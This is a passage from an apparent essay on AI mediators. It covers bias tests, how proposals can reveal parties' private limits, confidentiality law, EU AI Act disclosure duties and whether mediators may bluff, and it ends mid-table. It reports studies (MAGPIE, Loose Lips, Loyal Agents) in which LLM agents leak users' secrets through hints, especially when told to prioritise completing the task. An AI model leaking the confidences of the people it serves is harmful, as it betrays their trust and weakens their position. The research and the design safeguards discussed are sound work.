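In a live conversation, the parties also react to what the model says, so after the first few messages the two runs are no longer the same case. The operator can reduce this problem by using simulated parties that follow fixed instructions, much as Hale and Gratch used a language model as their buyer. But they may not hesitate, ramble or lose their temper as real parties do.

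### Favouritism that survives a swap

A model that proposes 7,800 in both orders passes the test, but it may still favour sellers, high prices, or whatever figure appeared most often in its training data. The operator could look at the seller's average share over hundreds of sales, but a share of 60 percent doesn't prove bias by itself. If similar vans sell for 8,500, a price of 7,800 is generous to Ben. The swap test is attractive because it doesn't require a view of what a balanced outcome would be, but the operator needs one to decide that a model leans towards one kind of outcome.

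The test also can't correct for unequal facts. If Ben's lawyer supplies a mechanic's report and Ana supplies nothing, the model will get the same one-sided evidence in either order. It can pass every swap and still write up a sale at 6,500 because nobody mentioned the market price. That may satisfy the mediator's duties if they concern only the process, but not if they concern the result.

The case of Paul and Hazel shows a third gap. An AI mediator that handled them as the human one did might have spent the session on Britvale even if Paul had spoken first, and the final plan would then have been the same in both orders. To find out whether it was favouring Hazel, an operator could swap their circumstances, so that Paul lived in the family home with the children and Hazel slept at her sister's. If the mediator still explored ways to keep the home, it was favouring an outcome, but if it began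 to explore a sale, it was favouring the wife.

That comparison has to use the whole conversation, because the final terms won't show which options the mediator ignored. Greatbatch and Dingwall needed a painstaking transcript for this, but an operator can work from its own records. For each option a party raises, the operator could count the mediator's objections and its questions about how the option would work, and note whether it asks both parties for their views before moving on. The counts needn't be equal, because one option may be simpler or plainly impossible. But if the mediator asked seven questions about Hazel's plan and none about Paul's, the operator should have to explain why. Paul had no such count in the real session, and at the end he said only that he had sometimes felt things would be better in a solicitor's hands.

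## Whether a mediator can use each side's secrets without giving them away

The records that would let an operator catch a mediator favouring one plan also contain whatever the parties said in private, including Ana's 6,000 and Ben's job on Friday. A mediator must not tell Ben what Ana said in caucus, nor tell outsiders, including judges, the operator's staff and companies that train models. It also must not reveal her secret through its proposals. The American Model Standards cover this with one word, when they forbid a mediator to pass on caucus disclosures "indirectly". This duty is the hardest to keep, because a mediator can break it without repeating anything Ana said.

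### What the secrets are for

A mediator needs to hear secrets to be of much use, even though hearing them creates the risk of a leak. Brown and Ayres (1994) argued in *Economic Rationales for Mediation* that mediators create value by controlling the flow of private information between the parties. A mediator can learn the worst terms each side would accept and end the talks if no deal would satisfy both. If a deal is possible, the mediator can hold the parties to an equal split of the gains. The mediator can also pass on a deliberately vague version of what one side said in caucus.

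If Ana and Ben are about to give up, a mediator who knows that she would accept 6,000 and he would pay 9,000 can tell them both that a deal is possible without revealing how far their limits overlap. If Ana's minimum had been 9,200, the mediator could have ended the talks after ten minutes, and Ben would have learned only that she wanted more than 9,000.

*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, a study of international conflicts, concludes that mediators are effective mainly because they supply critical information about the disputants' limits. A government is free to supply information it gathered itself, but a mediator who heard it in a private caucus has to use it without revealing it.

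Simulations with language models suggest that detailed information about what each side values can help a mediator even when it makes direct negotiation less successful. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two agents traded in 30 small markets, either by negotiating directly for up to eight turns or by voting on a mediator's proposal. When they negotiated directly, all four models tested produced larger total gains with coarse information about what each side valued than with full information. The mediator did best with full information and came close to the maximum total gain. With little or coarse information, it did worse than direct negotiation, because the agents could learn from each other as they talked while the mediator had only the information it was given. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, since the mediator aimed for the largest total gain and each negotiator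 for its own gain. Still, the results suggest that keeping secrets from a mediator can reduce the total gain.

The mediator also gets the information only if Ana trusts it to stay secret. *Managing a conflict* (2021), an economic analysis of alternatives to court, treats people's reluctance to reveal what they know as one of two basic constraints on the design of any such process. (The other is that the law still applies.)

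### What Ben can work out from 7,500

Suppose Ana and Ben both know that the mediator always proposes the midpoint of their two limits. Ben has told the mediator that his limit is 9,000, and the mediator proposes 7,500. Ben can work out that Ana's limit is 2 × 7,500 − 9,000 = 6,000, and Ana can work out that Ben's is 2 × 7,500 − 6,000 = 9,000. Each now knows the other's limit, even though the mediator repeated nothing from either caucus.

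This doesn't harm the sale if both accept immediately. But Ben can turn down 7,500 and offer 6,100, knowing that Ana would still rather sell to him than to the dealer. He could have worked out Ana's limit even if he had lied about his own. If he had claimed a limit of 8,000, the mediator would have proposed 7,000, and 2 × 7,000 − 8,000 is also 6,000.

Hiding the formula helps less than it seems to, because a landlord with 200 cases a year can compare the limits he gave with the proposals he received and make a good guess at the formula. A tenant with one case can't do this, so secrecy would protect the tenant's limit less than the landlord's.

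Any proposal that depends on Ana's limit, whether or not it is a midpoint, reveals something about that limit. If the mediator would propose the same price whatever limit she gave, Ben would learn nothing about it, but Ana would have no reason to disclose it. A mediator who uses secrets can only promise to reveal little, so somebody has to measure how much it reveals.

Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, offer a way to do that. They call a leak explicit when an agent states the secret, and implicit when the conversation gives a reader enough clues to infer it with high confidence. For example, an assistant that mentions a patient's sertraline prescription and regular psychotherapy implicitly discloses the patient's depression. They measure leakage by how far an observer's belief moves between the start of the conversation and a later point. Say Ben begins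 by thinking that Ana's limit is equally likely to be anything from 5,000 to 8,000. The midpoint proposal narrows that range to a single number. Learning only that her limit was no higher than 7,500 would rule out a sixth of the range.

### Blurring the price

A mediator can arrive at the same 7,500 in ways that give away much less:

| How the mediator arrives at 7,500 | What Ben can infer about Ana's limit | Main cost |
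|---|---|---|
| Exact midpoint of the limits | It is 6,000 | Both limits are exposed |
| Midpoint rounded to the nearest 500 | Between 5,500 and 6,500 | Misses some deals when the limits are close |
| Midpoint plus or minus a random amount up to 600 | Between 4,800 and 7,200 | Luck decides part of the split |
| Market price, proposed only if both limits allow it | No higher than 7,500 | Misses deals when both limits are above or below the market |

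Rounding can fail when the two limits are close together. If Ana's limit were 7,100 and Ben's 7,300, the midpoint of 7,200 would round to 7,000 and Ana would refuse, although both would have accepted any price between their limits.

Random amounts have the same weakness. If the limits are 600 apart and the mediator adds or subtracts a random amount of up to 600 from the midpoint, half of its proposals will fall outside the zone of agreement. Ana and Ben's limits are 3,000 apart, so both could accept any of these proposals, but one of them could lose up to 600 by chance. The mediator also has to draw the random amount once and keep it for the whole case. If Ben could collect 15 proposals, each with a new random amount, he could average them and estimate Ana's limit with a typical error of about 180.

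The market price seems the best choice for a van. The mediator then uses the limits only to check whether the proposal could succeed, and Ana can justify the price to herself afterwards. This is no help in a quarrel between business partners, where there may be no market price.

### Hiding the votes and leaving the price alone

The mediator can also control what each party learns about the other's answer. Ana and Ben vote in private, and the mediator announces a deal only if both accept. If Ben says no to 7,000, he can't tell whether Ana said yes, so she can accept that price without weakening her position. But if he says yes and there is no deal, he learns that she refused. Adri, by contrast, shows each side the other's votes. If Ben rejected 7,000 and saw that Ana had accepted, he would know that her limit was no higher than that and could push for a lower price. Hiding the votes makes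 the next round harder, though, because the parties know less about why the last proposal failed.

A mediator can instead leave the price where the parties put it, so that the price carries no new information about their limits. In Yang and Nyarko's web-domain experiment, the model left the price unchanged in 73 of its 75 proposed revisions and lowered it in the other two. It mostly added terms on matters such as payment and transfer.

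The added terms can also reveal other kinds of information. If the draft says Ben must pay by Friday, he can guess that Ana needs money. He can't use this to reopen a settled price, but he could use it the next time they negotiate. This matters more between a landlord and a tenant than when one stranger sells another a van.

Routine terms give away less than unusual ones. Yang and Nyarko found terms on closing dates or payment in 70 of the 75 proposals, so a negotiator who saw one could infer very little about the other side. A mediator could put a payment date in every draft and let the parties strike it out. A clause lending the van to Ana's brother on Saturdays, however, could only have come from Ana. Before Ben sees a term like that, the mediator should show it to Ana and ask whether she minds what it reveals. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction, fairness and the content of the deals,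 but not how much either side could infer from a draft.

### What language models let slip

All these methods assume that the mediator can avoid revealing a secret outright, and language models are not reliable at that. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiations written for groups of three to seven AI agents. Each agent had a role, some facts it could share and some that would hurt it if they came out. The secrets mattered to the outcome, so an agent couldn't ignore them. In one case, officials and companies had to agree on a plan to add renewable power to a grid, and one official urgently needed a deal because of a new data centre that had to stay secret. The GPT-5 agent playing that official told another agent that a "new mega project" was coming.

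The researchers ran the negotiations with and without an explicit list of what to keep private. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether each secret could be inferred from it.

| Model | Secrets leaked without the list | Secrets leaked with the list | Disclosed in full with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
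| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Most leaks were hints. For example, an agent whose user secretly expected a personal payment might remark that the project would help the user's finances and career. A mediator might similarly say, "I think Ana has some flexibility", which sounds harmless but could cost her several hundred.

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) ran 4,410 two-agent conversations on everyday tasks, such as writing to a landlord or talking to a psychiatrist. Each agent's profile had an average of 147 personal details. They measured leakage as the share of all the details unsuitable for that conversation that an agent disclosed in full. *MAGPIE* measures leakage differently, so its much higher rates are not directly comparable. For one small reasoning model with no privacy instruction, the rate in *Loose Lips* rose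 from about 1.6 percent after one turn to about 4.9 percent after six. A small Llama model stayed below about 1 percent at both lengths.

An instruction to respect privacy lowered the leakage rate by at most two percentage points, and by much less for several models. Another instruction, which stressed that the agent must accomplish the task, raised leakage by 39 percent on average, even though it also told the agent not to share private information. An operator who tells a mediator to protect confidences but, above all, to get a settlement may see a similar increase.

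Sharma and colleagues think leaking secrets and completing the task are linked, because none of their seven models did well at both, though they tested only fairly small open models. In *MAGPIE*, negotiations that leaked more also tended to meet more of the task's requirements, but GPT-5 leaked the least of the five models and generally completed the most. The link may therefore weaken as models improve. It hasn't disappeared, since *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation.

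None of these agents was a mediator, so the percentages don't apply to mediators. Each agent represented one side and often had to say something about its own position to make progress. A mediator can use Ana's limit without mentioning it, which should make it easier to stay silent. But it holds secrets from both sides and talks to both, and the most persuasive thing it could say to Ben is often something Ana told it. Like these agents, a mediator will probably tend to drop hints when a deal is close, and instructing it not to will probably be a weak safeguard.

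### Keeping Ana's interview away from Ben

An operator can avoid relying on the model's discretion by making sure the model talking to Ben never sees what Ana said. Yang and Nyarko used one agent to interview the parties and another to draft the proposal. The drafter read both interviews but never chatted with anyone, so nobody could coax a secret out of it. This protects secrets much better than an instruction not to reveal them, but only in conversation. The draft itself can still give them away, because the agent writing it has read both interviews.

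The notes that pass between the two models also need care. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four older models a file of personal data and a policy on sharing it, then varied who was supposedly asking. In plain text, the models leaked data in 94.8 percent of cases when the recipient was an AI agent and 83.3 percent when it was a human. The rates are high because most requests tried to extract the data; in a test without such pressure, the rate was 12 percent. A follow-up on GPT-4o found that describing the recipient as a human engineer also made the model less careful, so the technical setting may matter more than the recipient being a machine. The effect did not replicate in a follow-up on Llama 3.3 70B.

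The difference between human and AI recipients almost vanished when the models had to answer in a structured data format. That suggests having the interviewer pass information to the drafter in a fixed form, with entries such as "payment this week, worth 500 to seller". An interviewer writing freely might add that Ana is getting divorced, which the drafter doesn't need. But the form would also have no place for the mechanic Ana could have introduced to Ben.

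To find out whether the mediator leaks secrets anyway, an operator could adapt the swap test. The operator would run the mediator on the same case twice, with Ana's limit at 6,000 and then at 7,000, and ask another model that sees only Ben's side to guess which run is which. Over 100 pairs, random guessing would get about 50 right and rarely more than 60. The score should stay in that range until the mediator proposes terms. After that, it will be higher if the proposed price depends on the limits, and the operator must decide how high is acceptable.

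Huang and colleagues use a similar guesser for training. After their model replies to a counterparty, a second model that hasn't seen the private facts tries to reconstruct them from the reply, and a judge scores the result. The reward is the reply's usefulness minus half its leakage score, in which serious secrets count up to three times as much as minor ones. This training reduced leakage per reply by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with eight billion parameters.

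The size of the penalty for leakage can change which reply training favours. Suppose Ana's limit has a weight of 3, her need for cash 2 and her brother's use of the van 1. A fully useful reply gives away the limit, a third of the truth about the cash and nothing about her brother. Its leakage is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33) / 6 = 0.61. If the penalty is half the leakage, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.61, or about 0.70. A reply that reveals nothing but is two-thirds as useful gets 0.67, so training would slightly favour the reply that exposed her limit. If the penalty were the full leakage, the leaky reply would get only 0.39, and training would clearly favour the discreet one.

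### Staff, vendors and the training set

Ana may not realize that several companies could hold a copy of what she says in her caucus. The operator keeps a log, the company that supplies the model may keep another, and on Adri the human provider can read the private feedback. An honest operator would tell her that "private" means only that Ben can't see what she says.

The Virginia Judicial System's guide for mediators lists what to find out before using an AI service: how it protects the parties' privacy, where and for how long it stores their information, how it destroys that information, what encryption it uses, and whether the data is used for training. It tells mediators to report security breaches promptly. It also suggests asking a general chatbot about its own privacy practices, which is poor advice because a chatbot can easily be wrong about its maker's contracts. The guide calls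 primary sources, such as the privacy settings, the most reliable place to look.

Training on transcripts can harm people even if the model never repeats a sentence from them. A model trained on thousands of eviction cases may learn how much tenants usually concede, and use that to press the next tenant.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that couldn't give away the parties' secrets. It would keep no memory of a case, run in a sealed environment, and give only the kinds of answer everyone had agreed on beforehand. The parties could verify which model and instructions were running. In the paper's example, two rich people want to know who has more money without revealing how much they have. Each enters a figure, and the model may reply only "first" or "second". Ana and Ben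 could likewise enter their limits and get back only "a deal is possible" or "no deal".

The Google researchers admit that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography because they depend on how a model behaves instead of on a mathematical proof. The hardware was not ready either, because the secure modes of the Nvidia H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism for keeping data in memory confidential or ensuring that the model retained nothing.

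Running a model in a secure enclave also doesn't stop it from leaking its inputs through its answers, as Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They trained a model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites any answer containing sensitive information, and they report negligible leakage. But they define a leak as sensitive input appearing in the output, word for word or in paraphrase, so a monitor checking for Ana's 6,000 would let through a proposal of 7,500.

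Cryptography can go further and keep the numbers from the mediator itself. A design in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) has one mediator suggest agreements while two others compute on pieces of the parties' private information. In the simplest version, Ana splits her limit of 6,000 into random pieces, say 2,300 for one server and 3,700 for the other, and Ben splits his limit of 9,000 into 5,500 and 3,500. Each server subtracts Ana's piece from Ben's, which gives 3,200 and −200. These add up to the surplus, 3,000, though neither server has seen either limit. Real systems draw the pieces from a huge range, so that one piece reveals nothing. If the two servers collude, they can recover both limits.

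Yet if the system announces the surplus, Ben can subtract 3,000 from 9,000 and get 6,000. It should announce only whether the surplus is positive. Cryptography protects the calculation, but the parties can still draw inferences from the answer. Cryptography is also practical only for simple calculations. Duddu and He note that running a language model under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one), which is too slow for an interview about Ana's plans.

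Ana needs the log if she wants to complain, and the operator needs it to check for favouritism, so it should be kept after the case ends, even though deleting it immediately would be simpler. A reasonable compromise is to announce a fixed retention period, encrypt the log, and open it only for a complaint or an independent audit.

### When a court wants the transcript

An operator that keeps a log may receive a court order for it. The law normally protects mediations from such orders, but lawmakers wrote the rules with human mediators in mind. Under the *Illinois Uniform Mediation Act* (2014), the state's version of a model law for American states, a party can refuse to disclose what people said in a mediation and can stop others from disclosing it. The Act defines mediation as a process in which a mediator helps the parties, and a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". It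 uses the word "person" where companies are included.

On a literal reading, a session run by a model alone is not a mediation because it has no mediator, so Ana would lose her own privilege along with the mediator's. But the Act covers mediation "provided by a person that holds itself out as providing mediation", which describes an operator such as Dyspute.ai well, and a judge might think that the law's aim of protecting frank talk applies just as much to a chatbot. The drafters' comment, which appears in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act*, says that a mediator needs no special qualification and that "conducts" favours no particular style of mediation. This suggests a broad definition, but not that anybody meant it to include software. No court appears to have settled the question.

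Until one does, the safest course is for a named human to conduct the mediation with the model's help. It is unclear whether a person who only watches a dashboard would count as conducting it. Ana and Ben can also sign a confidentiality agreement, which the Act recognizes, but it may not stop a court from ordering the operator to hand over the log.

California's law is a little more accommodating. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 1115* defines a mediator as a "neutral person" and includes anyone the mediator designates to assist. "Person" could cover the company behind a model, though hardly the model itself.

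Human mediators who use AI also risk forfeiting the legal protection for a party's secrets by typing them into a chatbot. *Does a Mediator Blow Privilege By Using AI?* (Kelly, 2026) discusses *US v. Heppner*, a February 2026 criminal case in which the defendant had put case documents into Claude and sent the results to his lawyer. The court rejected his claim of attorney-client privilege, partly because Claude is not an attorney and partly because people can lose a privilege by sharing the material with others. Kelly, who led the drafting of California's mediation law, thinks mediators there are safe in civil cases in state courts. California bars mediation communications from evidence as a matter of public policy, and sharing them doesn't waive the protection. He warns that in states that rely on a privilege instead, a judge might decide that a mediator gave it up by using a public chatbot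 whose terms let the company read or train on the conversation.

The wording of the Illinois Act makes such a waiver less likely than Kelly suggests, at least in Illinois. The Act allows a waiver only if all the parties expressly agree, and waiving the mediator's own privilege also requires the mediator's agreement. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service hardly counts as express agreement. Kelly is right that courts have often inferred a waiver from conduct in other settings, so a mediator would still be wise to use a service that promises confidentiality.

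The European Union's Mediation Directive of 2008, which covers cross-border civil and commercial disputes, defines a mediator as "any third person" whom the parties ask to conduct the process, which leaves the same doubt about whether software qualifies. Its rule on evidence is more helpful to operators, because under it neither mediators nor people involved in administering a mediation should have to testify about it. The exceptions are overriding reasons of public policy, such as protecting children or preventing harm to someone, and cases where a court needs the terms of an agreement to enforce it. The rule is about testimony, and whether it would also protect a stored transcript may depend on national law.

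If a court runs its own AI mediator, as the Los Angeles court may do, the transcripts could reach a judge who may rule on the dispute. The Illinois Act forbids a mediator to give such a judge a report or recommendation, apart from basic facts such as who attended and whether they settled. If the Act doesn't treat the model as a mediator, that ban may not apply to it, so the court would need its own rule to keep the transcripts from its judges.

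Even full privilege has exceptions. In Illinois, it doesn't cover a signed agreement, a threat or plan to commit violence, or statements used to plan or hide a crime. It also doesn't apply in some cases about the abuse or neglect of a child or vulnerable adult. A party can use what was said to prove malpractice by the mediator, which would help Ana if the model had bullied her. In a felony case or an attempt to undo the settlement, a judge can admit evidence after a closed hearing if it isn't available elsewhere and the need for it substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality. The court can't force the mediator to testify in a dispute over the settlement, but an operator that isn't legally a mediator may not be able to claim that protection for its log.

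These exceptions cover only what a court may hear later. The operator also needs a plan for emergencies, such as Ben typing at three in the morning that he is going to Ana's house with a knife. It has to settle in advance which messages a person will read at once and who will warn Ana or call the police, and it should tell both parties the plan before their first caucus.

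## What a mediator must disclose, and whether it may bluff

The emergency plan is one of several things Ana and Ben should hear about before they agree to an AI mediator. Ana hasn't really chosen the process if she thinks the mediator is a person, or doesn't know that the other side picked and pays for the service.

### What a party needs to know before consenting

Each fact in the table below could change what a sensible person tells the mediator or how much she trusts its answers. The European Union already requires some of these facts to be disclosed, partly under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

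| What to disclose | Why a party needs it | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator is an AI | To decide how far to trust it | The AI Act, since August 2026 |
| Which company runs it | To know whom to complain to | EU data-protection law, for the company that controls the data |
| Who chose it, who pays, and how often each side has used it | The operator may want to keep a customer happy | Professional codes, which are voluntary or written for human mediators |
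| What the operator told it to aim for | To know how much weight to give its advice | No general rule |
| What it sees, who can read it and how long the operator keeps it | To decide what to say in caucus | EU data-protection law, for personal data |
| Its known errors | To know what to check | No general rule |
| How to reach a human or leave | To get out of a process that isn't working | Voluntary codes on leaving; EU consumer law on human review, from September 2028 |

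Operators have little reason to volunteer who their regular customers are. At Adri's base price of $299, a landlord with 200 cases is worth $59,800 a year to the operator. This could bias the model towards landlords even if nobody tells it to favour them, because the operator might keep whichever version landlords complain about least.

A contract can also name the mediator long before a dispute. 9to5 Docs made Dyspute.ai the default in its startup agreements, so a freelancer who signs one may have accepted an AI mediator without noticing. When the mediation begins, the operator should explain who chose the service, even if the contract already mentions it.

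Under the Model Standards, a human mediator must withdraw over a serious conflict of interest, even after disclosing it. An operator could adopt a similar limit, such as refusing cases from any customer who provides more than a tenth of its income. It could then keep the landlord as a customer only if its own income were at least $598,000 a year.

Ana also needs to know the model's aim because, if Kydd is right, she should discount warnings from a mediator whose only aim is a settlement. An operator can state the aim without publishing every threshold, even if it considers its instructions a trade secret or worries that a party could exploit them.

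"AI can make mistakes" is almost useless as a description of errors, because Ana can't tell what to check. An operator that has run swap tests can give her a number. A notice to a tenant might read:

> I am an AI mediator run by Example Mediation. Your landlord chose this service, pays for it and has used it 212 times this year. I am instructed to look for terms you both prefer to no deal. I do not predict what a court would decide. In tests, changing who spoke first moved my proposals by about 3 percent. Our staff can read this chat, and we delete it after two years. I will not repeat what you say here to your landlord, who may still infer some of it from my proposals. You can type "person" to reach a human or "stop" to leave.

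That fits on a phone screen. A longer document can hold the details, but the landlord's 212 cases belong in the part people will read.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), people must be told this clearly, at the latest when the interaction starts, so that they can make informed decisions, avoid relying on the system too much and adjust their trust. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out an exception where the use of AI is obvious. A mediation service would be unwise to rely on it, because a chat window headed "Adri" could easily belong to a person.

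The duty falls on the company that markets the system under its own name, so a company like Dyspute.ai would normally have it even if another firm had trained the underlying model. A court that built a mediator for its own use would be a provider too. The duty also covers companies outside the Union if people use the system's output there, though incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself.

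Anyone who deploys a system that infers people's feelings from biometric data, such as their voices or faces, has a separate duty to tell those people. In a workplace, disclosure may not be enough, because the Commission gives emotion recognition at work as an example of a practice the Act can prohibit. An agent that listened for anger in a dispute between colleagues might therefore be illegal even if the operator disclosed it.

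The guidelines are not yet as settled as the law they explain. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved the text but said that it would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The legal duty did not depend on that adoption. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a July amendment to the Act postponed several other deadlines but not the one for this duty.

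One of the postponed deadlines applies to "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, a provider may have to manage and test for risks, document how the system works, arrange human oversight and pass a conformity assessment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026). These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the category that includes dispute resolution. That category covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution.

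Most mediation seems to fall outside the EU's high-risk category for AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count mediation as alternative dispute resolution, but that category applies only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitrator's award has such effects, but on the Commission's reading a voluntary agreement or non-binding recommendation does not.

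This line is not entirely clear. A signed settlement is usually a contract, so "legal effects" must mean something narrower here than it usually does in law. Parties can also ask a court to make their settlement enforceable, which gives it the same effect as a judgment. The draft leaves such questions to national law and the individual case. The examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page don't help, because none involves mediation.

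An AI mediator is most likely to be high-risk if it analyses the parties' legal positions and drafts settlements that a court then makes binding. Adri offers no legal analysis, so it fits the category poorly. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the final version could define the category differently. The draft would impose heavier duties on software that helps an arbitrator assess a contract than on software that mediates alone. That makes sense if people who can refuse a deal need less protection, which is more true of Ana than of a tenant who faces an eviction hearing if she refuses.

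The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) will give consumers more protection. A dispute body that uses automated means to decide whether to take a case, or what its outcome should be, must tell the parties in advance. They can then ask a qualified, independent person from that body to review the outcome. Governments must apply the rules from 20 September 2028. The directive covers some mediation, because it applies to bodies that propose solutions or bring the parties together as well as those that impose a decision. It is unclear what a reviewer would do with a deal both sides had accepted, so the review would be most useful before the consumer accepted the model's proposal.

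The directive also limits the conflict of interest that arises when the trader alone employs or pays the people handling a dispute. In that case, the dispute body may see only data that is strictly related to the case and that one of the parties specifically provided. A shop's in-house mediator couldn't, for example, look through a customer's old purchases for signs that she gives in easily. The directive wouldn't cover Ana and Ben, since neither is a trader, but it would apply if Ben were buying from a dealer.

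### When a human mediator uses AI

The AI Act's duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI system doesn't seem to apply when a human mediator consults a chatbot during a break, because the parties never deal with the chatbot themselves. Mediators have to rely on professional guidance instead.

Tina Patterson, an arbitrator and mediator interviewed for the American Arbitration Association's *MedAItion*, treats disclosure as the default, advising mediators, "When in doubt, spell it out." She thinks they should disclose AI that influences their process or any document the parties will see, but needn't mention scheduling tools or spell-checkers, which don't analyse anyone's position. She would also have mediators tell the parties when they are not using AI. Her interviewers agree, and add that the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI supports this view. The opinion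 gives less support than they suggest, because it concerns lawyers and their clients and makes disclosure depend on the facts.

The Singapore Mediation Centre's guide, written with Microsoft, sets a narrower duty. Mediators should disclose their use of AI when the law, the applicable rules or the parties' agreement requires it, and transparency is "generally preferable" when the requirements are unclear. The guide is much stricter about secrets shared in caucus, which a mediator may not put into any AI tool without the party's consent and a clear, audited arrangement with the supplier.

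The guide's sample statement lists what the mediator will use AI for, such as summarising documents or suggesting options. In it, the mediator promises reasonable efforts to keep the information anonymous, acknowledges that the output may contain errors and bias, and invites questions about which tools they use. This is a decent start, but a mediator should also tell each party that she may refuse and that she may ask whether what she says in caucus will go into the tool, since the sample mentions neither.

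One argument for the narrower duty is that mediators don't normally report which books they read or which colleagues they asked for advice, but take responsibility for the result. But using an AI, unlike reading a book, can send Ana's figures to another company, and people may treat a proposal differently if a machine produced it. In the dispute over the broken lease, both sides resumed bargaining to avoid a hidden figure from ChatGPT.

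Mediators now use AI for more than proofreading. Cole's *Artificial Intelligence and Mediation* describes how members of a mediators' association fed it the offers so far and ran mock negotiations to predict where a case would settle. The predictions reportedly came within 5 percent of the outcome. But a mediator who believes a forecast may push the parties towards it, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. A party would surely want to know that the mediator had such a forecast.

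Others use AI during breaks to prepare a mediator's proposal. Several mediators disclose their use of AI in the mediation agreement and have met no resistance, so disclosure seems to do them little harm. Patterson's rule is the better one, but a mediator should also disclose any tool that receives the parties' information, even if none of its output reaches them. Cole also found that parties sometimes use AI without telling the mediator or the other side. A mediator could ask both sides about this at the start, though neither has to answer.

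### What mediators say between rooms

Honesty is harder for a mediator that has a secret to protect. James Coben, an American law professor, called manipulation and deception mediation's "dirty little secret" in the title of a 2000 article. The article is first on the reading list for *Mediation Manipulation* (EDNY ADR Department and Columbia Law School), an ethics colloquium involving a New York federal court's mediation staff. Coben's *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial* (2015) contrasts the "beautiful story" of self-determination and neutrality with lawsuits in which mediators keep the parties apart. Separate rooms make it possible for a mediator to deceive, because Ana can't hear what Ben said and has to rely on the mediator's account.

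Some practitioners defend limited deception by mediators. Krivis (2007), in *The truth about deception in mediation*, called deception the "raw material" that drives the negotiation of lawsuits. He thought society tolerates limited uses of it, though they often have drawbacks. Cooley, in *Mediation Magic*, compared mediators to magicians. He defended the practice on the grounds of consent, since people who accept private caucuses know that the mediator will control what each side hears, much as an audience knows that a magician will mislead it.

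Lawyers already work under a rule that permits some bluffing. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), lawyers who represent a party in a caucused mediation may not make false statements of material fact, but statements about how far a client will compromise ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. Ben's lawyer may therefore say that Ben will never pay more than 7,000, even if he would, but may not invent a written offer from another seller.

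That permission should not extend to the mediator. If Ana expects Ben's lawyer to bluff, she can discount what the lawyer says, but she listens to the mediator because the mediator isn't on Ben's side. She also may not know that lawyers bluff. Colorado Lawyer's *From Gladiators to Counselors* raises this problem for people without lawyers, especially in court-ordered mediation, along with the question of what standard of truthfulness a mediator should require of the participants. If mediators have to worry about a party bluffing inexperienced people, they shouldn't take advantage of that inexperience by bluffing themselves.

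A mediator can reword what one side says without deceiving the other. If Ben says, "That crook wants 8,000 for a wreck," the mediator can tell Ana that Ben is worried about the van's condition and thinks 8,000 is too much. The Singapore Mediation Centre's guide includes a prompt for this kind of rewording, which tells the AI to keep the substance and not to "soften a genuine deadline or condition into something vague". If Ben has said he will buy another van on Friday and Ana hears only that he would like to move quickly, she could lose the sale. An AI mediator can reduce the risk by showing Ben the softened message before sending it.

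Exaggeration is harder to excuse. Suppose Ben buys the van, the gearbox fails and he sues for the repair. A mediator who wants a settlement might tell Ana that her chance of winning is 35 percent, then tell Ben that his is also 35 percent. If one of them must win, the chances should add up to 100 percent, not 70. Neither party can spot this because each hears only one estimate, but an operator can compare the estimates its model gave both sides.

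### "Would she take 7,000?"

In the original negotiation, Ana has told the mediator in caucus that her limit is 6,000. Ben asks, "Would she take 7,000?" The true answer is yes, but Ana hasn't authorised the mediator to give it.

A lie would protect her. Suppose the mediator replies, "No, but she might take 7,500." If Ben offers that, they each gain 1,500, whereas at 7,000 he would have gained 2,000 and she 1,000. This is about as strong as the case for lying gets, because the lie keeps a secret and produces an even split. But it costs Ben 500, and he raised his offer because a mediator he was supposed to be able to trust told him something false. If his limit had been 7,200, the same lie might have ended a negotiation that should have succeeded.

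Cooley's appeal to consent doesn't justify the lie. Ben may have agreed to let the mediator keep things from him, but that doesn't mean he agreed to be lied to. If he had, he would have no reason to believe the mediator's answer. A buyer can't use a price he knows may be invented, even though a magician's audience can enjoy a trick it expects.

A hint such as "You might be pleasantly surprised" avoids the false statement but still gives away the secret, and Ben will offer 7,000 or try 6,500. The hint is tempting because the mediator can deny having told him anything, but that denial does nothing for Ana.

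Refusing to answer seems safe, but it depends on what the mediator would have done if the truth had been different. Suppose Ben starts out thinking there is an even chance that Ana would accept:

| Mediator's practice | Reply if Ana would accept | Reply if she would not | Chance Ben should then give to her accepting |
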